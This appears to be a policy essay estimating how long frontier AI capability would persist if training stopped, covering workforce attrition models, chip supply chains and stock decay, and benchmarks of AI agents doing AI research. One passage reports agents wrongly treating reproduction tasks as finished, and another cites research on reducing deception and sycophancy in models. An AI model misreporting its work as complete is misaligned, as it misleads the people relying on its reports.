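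Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts AI "authors and inventors", identified by their papers, datasets and models. It lists about 523,000 of them in 21 countries, including 220,520 in the United States. The American count is less than half of CSET's, probably because many engineers never publish anything. If the other 20 countries have as many unpublished engineers for each author, the 21 together have about 1.2 million AI developers. The count leaves out China, which must add several hundred thousand more. Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, compared with 46 for American institutions. A reasonable guess for the world is therefore one to two million AI developers.

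Far fewer people do research. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, drew about 26,000 people in 2025. Sixteen leading conferences together drew about 101,000, but that total includes people who attended online and counts some people several times.

Frontier staff are much harder to count. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes its figure from the company's registration filing. Other figures are less reliable. Claw Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI planned to add 3,500 people to reach 8,000, and put Google DeepMind at around 3,000 and Anthropic at only about 1,500. The difference between the two Anthropic figures shows how quickly such numbers go out of date. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post, found that market research firms often give higher staff numbers than the press does, and could not explain why.

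Staff numbers also include many people who have nothing to do with training. According to Interconnects, modelling researchers are a minority of the staff at leading AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI Companies* database, OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside its AI division. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Google's existing sales organisation distributes its Gemini models. The totals also leave out contractors.

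Author lists come closer to identifying the people who can build frontier AI, but each company has its own rules about whom to credit. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model lists about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists more than 500. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000, far more than could have worked closely on the training.

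If about ten companies have trained frontier models with 200 to 500 people each, that makes 2,000 to 5,000 people. The number with experience is higher because some have left and been replaced. EA Crux Project's *AI Talent Market Dynamics* estimates, without a count, that frontier development depends on roughly 5,000 to 10,000 people. A convenient starting point is 5,000, but the true number could be half or triple that.

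Only a small part of that group could lead a run. Open Signal (2026) suggests that a frontier run needs 50 to 100 specialists, but doesn't explain how it reached the figure. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2026, a threshold about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Ten such runs would need 500 to 1,000 specialists if nobody worked on two of them. Most of them would have had narrower jobs than leading the run. According to Interconnects, core teams stay small as companies grow, each company does only a few large pretraining runs a year, and it seems impossible to spread the final decisions on design and data over more people. If one specialist in five could lead a run, there would be 100 to 200 such people in the world.

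| Group | Rough number | How solid is the figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | More than 1 billion | Measured, for one product |
| Model trainers | 1 to 2 million | Extrapolated from measured counts that leave out China |
| Frontier staff | About 5,000, perhaps 2,500 to 15,000 | A guess, informed by staff numbers and author lists |
| Leaders | 100 to 200 | A guess that rests on other guesses |

By this estimate, there are not many more leaders than the 50 to 80 good weapons designers the United States had in the Cold War. But far more people could learn the job, since at least a million already know how to train some kind of model.

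### Where they work and how often they move

The United States has about 42 per cent of the authors and inventors in the 21 countries Stanford covers. Frontier staff are even more concentrated, since most leading laboratories are in the San Francisco area, London and a few Chinese cities.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. Its chart shows arrivals minus departures, so part of the fall may come from people leaving. The net gain averaged 26 people a month in 2025, compared with a peak of about 325 in 2022. Both numbers are very small compared with the 220,000 already there, so these flows will not change where the skill is for many years.

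The flow of researchers between China and the United States matters more for the frontier, and the Stanford count leaves it out. Epoch AI says that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Pay may be one reason, since new researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. American laboratories therefore gain more experienced people than they lose, though Chinese companies have still trained models close to the frontier.

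Moves between companies get more attention, but nobody has measured how common they are. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* lists 27 publicly reported moves of researchers between six leading laboratories from January 2025 to August 2026, including twelve from OpenAI to Meta. The list is a minimum, because reporters follow famous researchers and most engineers change jobs without an announcement. Meta hired three of the twelve as a group from OpenAI's Zurich office, where they had worked together. A group can bring some of the shared working habits that a single recruit would leave behind.

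Very high pay does not stop people leaving. Kabir (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* that Anthropic spent an average of about $107,000 per employee per month, including shares, in the third quarter of 2026. Kabir also mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year.

When a researcher moves between leading laboratories, a second laboratory gains the skill, but the number of people who have it stays the same. New companies add to that number, because the founders have to teach the people they hire. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has tracked senior staff leaving for such firms. David Silver, who led work on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, now runs one whose co-founders include two other former DeepMind scientists.

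Skill has spread fastest inside the laboratories. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so at least four in five had been there for less than two years. The company kept releasing leading models while it trained them. Many of the recruits were not researchers, and some had learned the work at rival companies, but growing this fast would still have been very difficult if each recruit had needed five years to become useful, as weapons designers did.

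### If frontier training stopped

Suppose that every country stopped frontier training and nobody new learned it. If a fixed share *a* of the people with experience leaves each year, the number left after *t* years is:

**N(t) = N(0) × (1 − a)^t**

With 5,000 people at the start and 10 per cent leaving each year, about 3,000 would remain after 5 years and about 600 after 20.

Those who remain would also get out of practice. If each person loses a share *f* of their remaining skill each year, the group is worth as much as this many people in full practice:

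**E(t) = N(0) × [(1 − a) × (1 − f)]^t**

The table starts from 5,000 people and shows how much the result depends on the two rates. The last column gives the time until the equivalent of 100 people is left, which Open Signal estimates is enough for one core team.

| Leave each year (*a*) | Skill lost each year (*f*) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Years until 100 are left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
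| 5% | 0 | 3,900 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 76 |
| 10% | 0 | 3,000 | 1,700 | 600 | 37 |
| 20% | 0 | 1,600 | 540 | 60 | 18 |
| 10% | 5% | 2,300 | 1,000 | 220 | 25 |
| 10% | 20% | 970 | 190 | 7 | 12 |

After 20 years, the estimates range from 7 people to 1,800. The starting number matters much less than the rates of leaving and fading. With 10 per cent leaving each year and no fading, starting from 10,000 people instead of 5,000 would delay the fall to 100 by less than seven years.

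Both rates are guesses. No source measures how many frontier staff leave AI each year, and individual cases are little help in estimating it. Jacob Coxon, for example, left the industry in September 2026, aged 27, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Nobody has measured how fast the skill fades, either. The figures for shipyards and aircraft plants are a poor substitute because they measure slower work, not lost ability. If the model used Benkard's estimate for Lockheed, a loss of about 40 per cent a year, it would leave less than one person after 14 years.

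### Leaving a job is not forgetting it

The projection's biggest weakness is that it treats people who leave the field as if they could no longer build frontier AI. If frontier training stopped, many of these people would change jobs within months, since companies would be unlikely to keep paying them more than a million dollars a year for work they weren't allowed to do. But they would still remember most of what they knew. Someone who left to write banking software in 2027 could return in 2032 if a government or company asked.

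Death and retirement would take much longer to empty the group. In rich countries, about 95 per cent of people aged 30 live to at least 50. Nobody has measured the typical age of frontier staff, but about 30 seems likely in such a young industry. If so, more than 4,700 of the 5,000 would still be alive and young enough to work after 20 years. After 50 years they would be about 80, and hardly any would still be young enough to work. Assuming a constant rate of loss removes too many people in the first decades and too few later. At 5 per cent a year, about a hundred would still be available after 76 years.

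They might not agree to come back. Coxon resigned over the risks of AI, and others who had lived through a worldwide halt might share the view that led to it. The projection counts those who could do the work, but a secret project could approach only some of them and persuade fewer.

Skill probably does not fade at a steady rate either. People probably forget the names of settings and the order of steps much sooner than they lose their judgment. If 30 per cent of the skill never fades and the rest fades at 20 per cent a year, the 600 people left after 20 years in the second row of the table are equivalent to about 190 people in full practice, compared with 7 if all of the skill fades at that rate. The 30 per cent figure is invented, but some lasting share is more plausible than none.

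The model is too optimistic in one respect, because it adds people up as if 200 experts in 200 different towns were as good as a laboratory. The transactional knowledge that links specialists in chips, data, software and testing would be lost quickly once the teams broke up. Veterans who came back together would have to rebuild it, and some specialties might be missing.

### Where replacements would come from

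A halt to frontier training could let other machine learning continue. Hospitals, banks and weather services would still train small models, and universities would still teach the methods. Physicists and engineers would still run very large calculations on thousands of processors and deal with many of the same hardware faults that occur in frontier training. Some of these people would come close to having frontier skills without joining a frontier project.

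If *R* such people join the pool each year, it stops shrinking at *R*/*a* people, when arrivals balance departures. With 50 people joining and 10 per cent of the pool leaving each year, it settles at 500. After 20 years it would hold about 1,050 people instead of 600, and almost half would be newcomers. Nobody knows what *R* would be, but it would depend on how large a model the rules still allowed people to train, since experience with 500 chips is better preparation for using 50,000 than experience with one chip.

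The pool could also grow again once work resumed. Anthropic's staff grew about 2.7-fold a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026. At that pace, a group of 600 veterans could grow to 5,000 people in a little over two years. A restarting group would probably grow more slowly, because it could not hire people rivals had already trained. But it could use the published training manuals and recruit from a million or more people who train models. It also might not need 5,000 people, since DeepSeek credited only about 200 for V3.

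In the long term, whether ordinary machine learning continues therefore matters more than whether the veterans leave. If it continues, losing every frontier specialist would set a new group back by roughly the time it takes to learn the work. If it also stopped, and universities no longer taught it, the pool of possible recruits would shrink over a generation, and newcomers would have to start from general mathematics and programming.

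### Does frontier experience go out of date?

Some people would object that the million model trainers don't matter, because only experience at the largest scale counts, very few people have it, and it loses its value within a year or two as methods change. The size of the pay packages suggests that employers believe much of this, as do the contracts that keep departing staff on paid leave before they can join a competitor. FutureSearch expects this "garden leave" to last 6 to 12 months for many senior researchers, and a company would have little reason to pay for it unless the delay made their knowledge less useful to a rival.

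The methods have changed quickly. A researcher who left at the start of 2024 would have missed nearly all the work on reasoning models, which now takes up much of post-training. But outdated knowledge may still be enough to repeat an old result. A researcher on garden leave falls behind because everyone else keeps working. If all the laboratories stopped, someone who knew how to train the best model of 2026 would still know how to train the best model in existence, and would lose that knowledge only by forgetting, which is slower.

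Changes in equipment would weaken this advantage. A group that restarted in 2046 might have different chips and software, and much of what the veterans remembered would be about faults in machines that no longer existed. The veterans would also be less necessary, because newcomers would be learning the new equipment at the same time. The knowledge most likely to keep its value is general, such as how to plan experiments and when to distrust a result.

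The scarcity argument is strongest for leaders. If there are 200 of them and 10 per cent leave each year without being replaced, about 24 remain after 20 years. If their skill also fades by 5 per cent a year, those 24 are equivalent to about 9 leaders in full practice. A country might then have none. But nobody had led a run on the scale of GPT-3 before OpenAI trained it in 2020, and the people in charge learned by working up to it from smaller models. Their successors could do the same, though more of their runs would fail.

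## Could advanced chips and the factories that make them be lost?

Restarting frontier training would require chips as well as people. Chips are the layer of AI capability most like the uranium and plutonium that MacKenzie and Spinardi wanted governments to control. They are physical objects, the best cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and only a few companies can make them. Unlike plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years, chips wear out. If people stopped making them, the supply would slowly run short, and people might forget how to make more.

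### From wafer to finished chip

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips and pay others to make them, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide by the campaign group PauseAI to where governments could interrupt the chip supply, puts TSMC's share of modern AI chips at roughly 90 per cent.

TSMC starts with wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that it buys from a few specialist firms. It coats each wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical that comes mostly from Japan. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the coating, and other machines then remove or add material along the pattern. After hundreds of such steps over about three months, the wafer holds dozens of large chips. Chipmakers label each generation of the process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

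The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. A laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second and turns them into a plasma that gives off the light. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. According to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*, each machine costs about $250 million and weighs around 180 tons, and ASML needed nearly two decades to perfect the design. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that the first consumer electronics with chips made this way went on sale in 2019.

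Much of the skill involved belongs to very few people. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* notes that Zeiss makes the EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only for ASML, so hardly anyone else has practised the craft. Each ASML machine has more than 100,000 components, and the company's engineers learned to combine them over many years of trials in customers' factories. TSMC's EUV manager described its staff and ASML's as "one team". In 2021, CSET asked seven industry experts what China most needed to make such equipment, and they rated skilled people about as highly as investment, blueprints and access to existing machines combined.

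TSMC's own skill lies largely in achieving a high yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A small drift in one machine can ruin chips without the damage showing until the final tests weeks later, and engineers then have to work out which of hundreds of steps went wrong. Even they don't always know which details matter. Intel, an American rival, has a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which a new factory reproduces every detail of an existing one that might affect the result. The policy is a sensible precaution against surprises like the missing impurity that delayed efforts to make Fogbank again.

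An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of thin memory chips stacked and joined by thousands of tiny vertical wires. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large amounts. Samsung had made memory for decades and owned all the necessary machines, but it spent more than a year trying to get one generation of these stacks through Nvidia's tests. In the last step, TSMC or a packaging company mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a shared base. The materials expand by different amounts as they heat up, so the package can warp and break its connections. Engineers who stack memory or package chips can write down temperatures and pressures, but they learn to diagnose a bad batch mainly by seeing other bad batches.

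### Moving the skill to Arizona

TSMC's new factories in Arizona show how hard it can be to move this skill to another country. The company announced the project in 2020 and planned to have the first factory in full production in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that TSMC pushed this back to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled staff to install the equipment.

TSMC solved much of the problem by moving people. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went to Arizona on three-year postings. Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona Plant Is Sending Engineers In Batches To Taiwan* (2025) describes American staff going to Taiwan to learn the 3 nm and 2 nm processes before trying them in Arizona. TSMC also advertises for engineers to transfer processes from Taiwan to factories abroad, as in its job listing *Senior Yield Enhancement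 Engineer*.

By October 2024 the factory's trial yields had passed those of comparable plants in Taiwan. It now makes 4 nm chips in volume and earns a profit, after about $1.25 billion of operating losses over four years. The next factory is due to start volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment for the third would begin to arrive that September.

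TSMC transferred its chipmaking skills to Arizona in about four and a half years, with a thousand experienced people and its factories in Taiwan still running. It could also buy the same machines from the same suppliers. If Taiwan's factories were lost but their staff and suppliers survived, rebuilding the first of them elsewhere would probably take about four or five years. Arizona still has labour shortages, and many of the Taiwanese engineers there are nearing the end of their postings.

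### China's attempt to build the machines

China is trying to replace the suppliers as well as the factories. No EUV machine has gone to China, because the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* summarises a Reuters investigation from December 2025, which found that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip.

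The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names. Recruiters especially sought recently retired engineers born in China. Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system* reports that a source told Reuters the prototype would not have been possible without the former employees' knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take apart old components and reassemble them while cameras film their desks, and they earn a bonus for each success. This is an attempt to record other people's tacit knowledge. The team has had the most trouble copying Zeiss's optics, which few of its ASML recruits would have made themselves.

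The Chinese government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. AI Futures Project expects commercial-scale production to take much longer. It based its forecasts on how long the same work took elsewhere, mostly at ASML, and calculated them in two ways. One starts from the year China's effort began and adds the time the global industry needed. The other matches China's latest prototype to the most similar old ASML machine and adds the time ASML needed from there. The forecasts also cover immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that shines light through water and can make chips down to about 7 nm by exposing the same layer of the chip several times.

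| Goal, at commercial scale | Method | Time it took elsewhere | Counted in China from | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV machines for 7 nm chips | Whole industry | 27 to 30 years | 2002 or 2011 | 2032 to 2038 |
| DUV machines for 7 nm chips | Matching machine | 8 to 11 years | 2025 | 2033 to 2036 |
| EUV machines for 5 nm chips | Whole industry | 23 years | 2015 or 2021 | 2038 to 2044 |
| EUV machines for 5 nm chips | Matching machine | 12 to 14 years | 2025 | 2037 to 2039 |

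These forecasts rest almost entirely on one company's history, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. Chinese engineers already know, for example, that tin works better than the xenon ASML tried first. China also has far more state money and can use AI for software and simulation. But its suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss had when ASML began.

News since the forecast has not changed the outlook much. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that a state-owned company had begun making DUV machines, with about five planned for the year and 20 for 2027. The machines still need testing, and JP Morgan analysts said that making a handful is very different from reliable mass production. In September a UBS analyst compared China's lithography with ASML's in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at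 a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*.

In October a Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. ASML's commercial machines use several hundred watts. The start-up hopes to mass-produce its source in three to five years (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). But a light source is only one part of the machine, and some experts doubt that China can develop a viable machine within a decade (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

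China's effort gives some idea of how long recovery would take if ASML and its suppliers closed. A country that started rebuilding the industry soon afterwards could hire many more veterans than China has hired, and would have ASML's drawings, so five to ten years seems a reasonable guess. After a generation the veterans would be gone, and rebuilding might take nearly as long as the original two decades of development. EUV lithography would then be closer to being uninvented than any other part of AI capability, although the rebuilders would know that the method works.

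### A proposal to dismantle the supply chain

In April 2026 the machine learning researcher David Krueger proposed deliberately eliminating AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would close the most advanced chip factories and the companies that equip them, and get rid of existing AI chips, under an international agreement that he thinks the United States and China would have to lead. They could buy out the companies and pay people well above the market price for any chips still unaccounted for. To stop anyone from starting again in secret, they might have to monitor people who had worked in the industry. MIRI, an AI safety institute, would go further and ban much AI research.

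Krueger's case depends on the industry being concentrated. The critical companies are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, and most AI chips sit in large data centres that are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ASML can also reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely. Krueger argues that acting on chips would need far less surveillance than waiting until dangerous AI is cheap, when governments might feel they had to monitor everyone.

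He also argues that no single TSMC employee knows how to make advanced chips, because only the company as a team can do it. In his view, this explains why Chinese industrial espionage has had less success against TSMC than in other industries. Sims called this kind of knowledge transactional. TSMC's experience in Arizona supports the argument, since the company sent more than a thousand engineers there rather than a few experts with a manual. But a small group can still take a lot of knowledge with it. Liang Mong Song left TSMC, worked at Samsung, and then joined SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. AI Futures Project credits him and the engineers he brought with turning SMIC into a global company. SMIC already had factories and staff, so his group did not have to supply every skill. That suggests closing TSMC would do the most to eliminate the know-how if no similar company survived for its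 engineers to join.

Krueger admits that his plan works less well the longer governments wait. Chipmaking skill spreads, more chips go into use, and the models that people can run on any leftover chips become more capable.

### How long the existing chips would last

The problem is growing fast as the stock of chips grows. Analysts measure the stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would provide the same computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article, puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which roughly 16 million were running.

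Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were new that year. It also reports that computing power sold per quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued in 2026, companies bought about 33 million more, and the total is now around 50 million. The total could be closer to 40 million, based on an estimate of American production quoted in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026), if one of Nvidia's B300 chips equals about 2.5 H100s.

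Nobody has published good figures on how long these chips last, but Meta's Llama 3 training run gives a rough failure rate. Faults in the chips or their memory caused about 220 of its 419 interruptions, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips failing each year. The permanent loss was probably smaller, because a restart or repair can bring a chip back.

An older example is the American supercomputer Titan, which ran for nearly seven years on 18,688 graphics chips. Engineers had to rework the chips' mountings or circuit boards three times to keep it going. George Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) analysed the failures and found that the chips' reliability depended on how well the machine cooled them. Companies often write off AI servers after five or six years, partly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. If nobody made newer chips, owners would have a strong reason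 to keep the old ones running.

Suppose production stopped with 50 million H100-equivalents in existence, and a fixed share *d* failed permanently each year. The number left after *t* years would be 50 million × (1 − *d*)^*t*. The table compares this with the number needed for a very large training run. A run of 10^27 operations, about fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4, would need about 325,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top speed.

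| Lost each year (assumed) | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Runs of 10^27 operations possible at once after 10 years | Years until too few remain for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 43 million | 37 million | About 110 | 165 |
| 9% | 31 million | 19 million | About 60 | 53 |
| 20% | 16 million | 5 million | About 17 | 23 |

A constant failure rate is too simple, since old machines tend to fail faster. If 9 per cent failed each year for five years and 30 per cent a year after that, about 5 million would be left after ten years, about as many as in the bottom row. So the longest times in the last column are not believable. Owners could slow the decline by running chips cooler, taking parts from broken servers, or keeping spares in storage, where they would wear very little.

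On these assumptions, frontier training would remain possible for at least a decade, and probably two, after chip production stopped. Compute would stop growing, which is a large change for an industry used to rapid expansion. To make training impossible sooner, governments would have to collect the existing chips.

If they found 99 per cent of 50 million, the remaining 500,000 would still be enough for one run of 10^27 operations, provided one group could gather most of them. At the end of 2024, when the stock was about 7 million, the missing 1 per cent would have been only 70,000. Some chips are already hard to trace. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute.

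Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Half a million H100-equivalents would equal about 25,000 servers of the kind that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, with eight B300s per server and each B300 equal to 2.5 H100s.

### Phones, games and older factories

An effort to collect chips from data centres would also miss ordinary graphics cards. If we assume that people own 100 million gaming cards, each a twentieth as fast as an H100, the cards together equal 5 million H100s. That total exaggerates what anyone could do with them, because the cards have little memory and their owners could connect them only through slow links. Slow links do not rule out training, since Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights in 2024 on chips spread over three continents. But the company used data-centre chips, and the model was tiny by frontier standards. Gaming cards matter more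 for running small models, which they already do well.

Older factories are a bigger gap. SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV, and CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that it used DUV machines that China had stockpiled from ASML. Feith quotes an estimate that Huawei, which depends on Chinese factories to make the AI chips it designs, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026. That is only 1 or 2 per cent of American production, but the higher figure equals about 400,000 H100s, more than enough for the large run in the table.

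Nvidia's A100, which OpenAI used to train GPT-4, also came from a 7 nm process without EUV. So losing EUV alone would take chipmaking back to about 2020, when factories could already make hardware good enough to train GPT-4. To set chipmaking back further, governments would have to close or convert the DUV factories too, which also make chips for cars, medical equipment and many other products.

Krueger thinks the public would lose little if chipmaking went back a decade, because phones and laptops have hardly improved in recent years. Apple and its customers might disagree, since TSMC's Arizona factory alone makes 100 million chips a year for the company, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). A good deal of AI would also still be possible with decade-old chipmaking. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip from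 2017 with about an eighth of the H100's speed, and a factory with 2016 equipment could make a similar chip.

Governments could instead let the advanced factories make phone chips and ban only AI chips. Inspectors could look for the high-bandwidth memory and special packaging that AI chips need. The public would lose much less, but TSMC, ASML and Zeiss would keep their staff in practice, as a civilian nuclear industry preserves some of the skills needed to build a bomb. If the agreement collapsed, the factories could probably return to making AI chips within a year or two, because only the memory and packaging lines would need rebuilding.

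### Getting more from each chip

Researchers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI finds that the price of using a finished model at a fixed level of performance has also been falling, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, though prices also reflect newer chips and competition.

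If methods improve by a factor *g* each year while a share *d* of the chips fails, the surviving stock is worth this much in today's terms:

**effective compute after *t* years = compute today × [(1 − *d*) × *g*]^*t***

Halving every eight months corresponds to a *g* of about 2.8. A *g* of only 1.10 would balance a loss of 9 per cent a year, and 1.25 would balance a loss of 20 per cent. Progress at about a fifth of the measured pace would therefore roughly cancel out the fastest decay in the table.

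Progress might not continue even at that pace, because researchers made these gains while their compute was growing quickly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for a 22,000-fold improvement that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed innovations from small models and measured how much compute each one had saved. Together with others from the literature, these innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain.

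Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer saves a little compute in a small training run, and its advantage grows with the size of the run. Allowing for this, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a roughly 6,900-fold gain, but only for frontier models. Small models had improved much more slowly.

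This finding means that losing chips would be more serious than the formula suggests. A secret group with a few hundred chips would benefit much less from modern methods than a large laboratory does. It would also struggle to discover the next method of this kind, because the advantage might not show up in any experiment small enough for it to run. If production merely stopped, laboratories would still have enough chips for runs of today's size, so their current methods would work as well as they do now. But they could no longer try much larger runs, and they could do fewer experiments as chips failed.

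## Will AI systems keep the know-how alive themselves?

A laboratory that had chips but no experienced staff might get help from an existing language model. Such a model has learned from much of what people have published about building language models, and developers now train models to do research. Bomb designers could never get instructions from an existing warhead. MacKenzie and Spinardi's case for uninvention depended on judgment being lost when the people who had it died. If a model has some of the equivalent judgment about building AI, anyone with the weights can copy it in a few hours.

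Nobody can read this skill off the numbers, so it resembles tacit knowledge, but it does not fade without practice.

### How much of the work can models do?

An agent is a model that can run programs and work through a task by itself. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October 2026 its researchers' agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so 46 per cent is not the share of all research that agents can do.

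An agent with a 46% success rate is much more useful to someone who can recognise its failures. Suppose a project has ten such tasks, each building on the last. If nobody checks the results, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.46^10, or about 1 in 2,400. Someone who spots every failure and has the agent try again would need about 22 attempts on average, if each attempt has the same chance of success. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents also rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, so the skills of the few people who can lead a training run are probably the least automated.

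*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could build the main parts of an AI system without internet access. Each agent had 4 to 12 hours per task, usually on four Nvidia chips, and competed against established systems built by people. In the first task, the agents started with a basic program and eight million web documents and had to train a language model from scratch. The score was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

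| Task | Measure | Human-built system | Claude Opus 5.5 | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model from scratch | Perplexity (lower is better) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 13.60 |
| Choose data for further training | Accuracy after a fixed final stage | 17.5% | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| Train a coding agent by trial and error | Tasks solved | 53.9% | 53.3% | 44.2% |
| Write software to run a large model for users | Simulated income per chip-hour | $8.18 | $11.52 | $0.75 |
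| Write the software that lets a model act as a coding agent | Average score | 0.438 | 0.468 | 0.421 |
| Share 16 chips among 28 models | Speed and completion score | 0.460 | 0.510 | 0.469 |

Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, roughly matched or beat the human-built system on every task, for about $425 in model fees. The comparison slightly favors Opus 5.5, because the human-built system for the first task was a published recipe designed for far longer runs. Opus 5.5 showed that it could train a good small model in 12 hours, but not that it knew more than the recipe's designers.

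The second task depended most on judgment. Agents had far more data than they could use, and every hour they spent on experiments left less time for the main run. Of the eight agents based on open-weight models, five did worse than a baseline that mixed all the datasets equally. Four of those left the model worse than if they had skipped this stage. They had trained on at most 2 billion tokens, while the other agents had used at least 5.9 billion.

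Two agents did better on the benchmark than established software for running a large model, although OpenAI's agents mostly failed at this kind of coding. The difference may be that the benchmark let agents start from scratch and maximise a single number, whereas code for a company's own researchers usually has to fit into a large system that other people depend on. The benchmark also used at most 16 chips, so it did not test how agents handle faults that appear only in very large runs.

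Repeating published work is closer to what a recovery would involve, and agents are still fairly poor at it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The highest success rate was 41 per cent for papers that came with code, data and weights, 27 per cent when the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model, and 15 per cent when the code was missing. The three groups contained different papers, so the missing files may not explain the whole decline. Failed attempts used only 29 per cent of their computing budget on average, which suggests that the agents often gave up or wrongly treated the task as finished.

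Agents may also add little where people have already found most of the improvements. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, studied a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that each further 1 per cent gain costs people very roughly $2,500 in labour. In preliminary runs, agents achieved little after spending more than $10,000. But someone recovering a lost capability would only need to get near the existing record.

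### When there is a score to improve

Agents do best when they can test their ideas against a clear score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that tried to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the results to choose the next method.

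For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of about six hours. Starting the agents with a human idea did not improve their results.

The contest favored the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was luck. The experiment is better evidence that agents can try many methods cheaply than that they have better ideas than the researchers.

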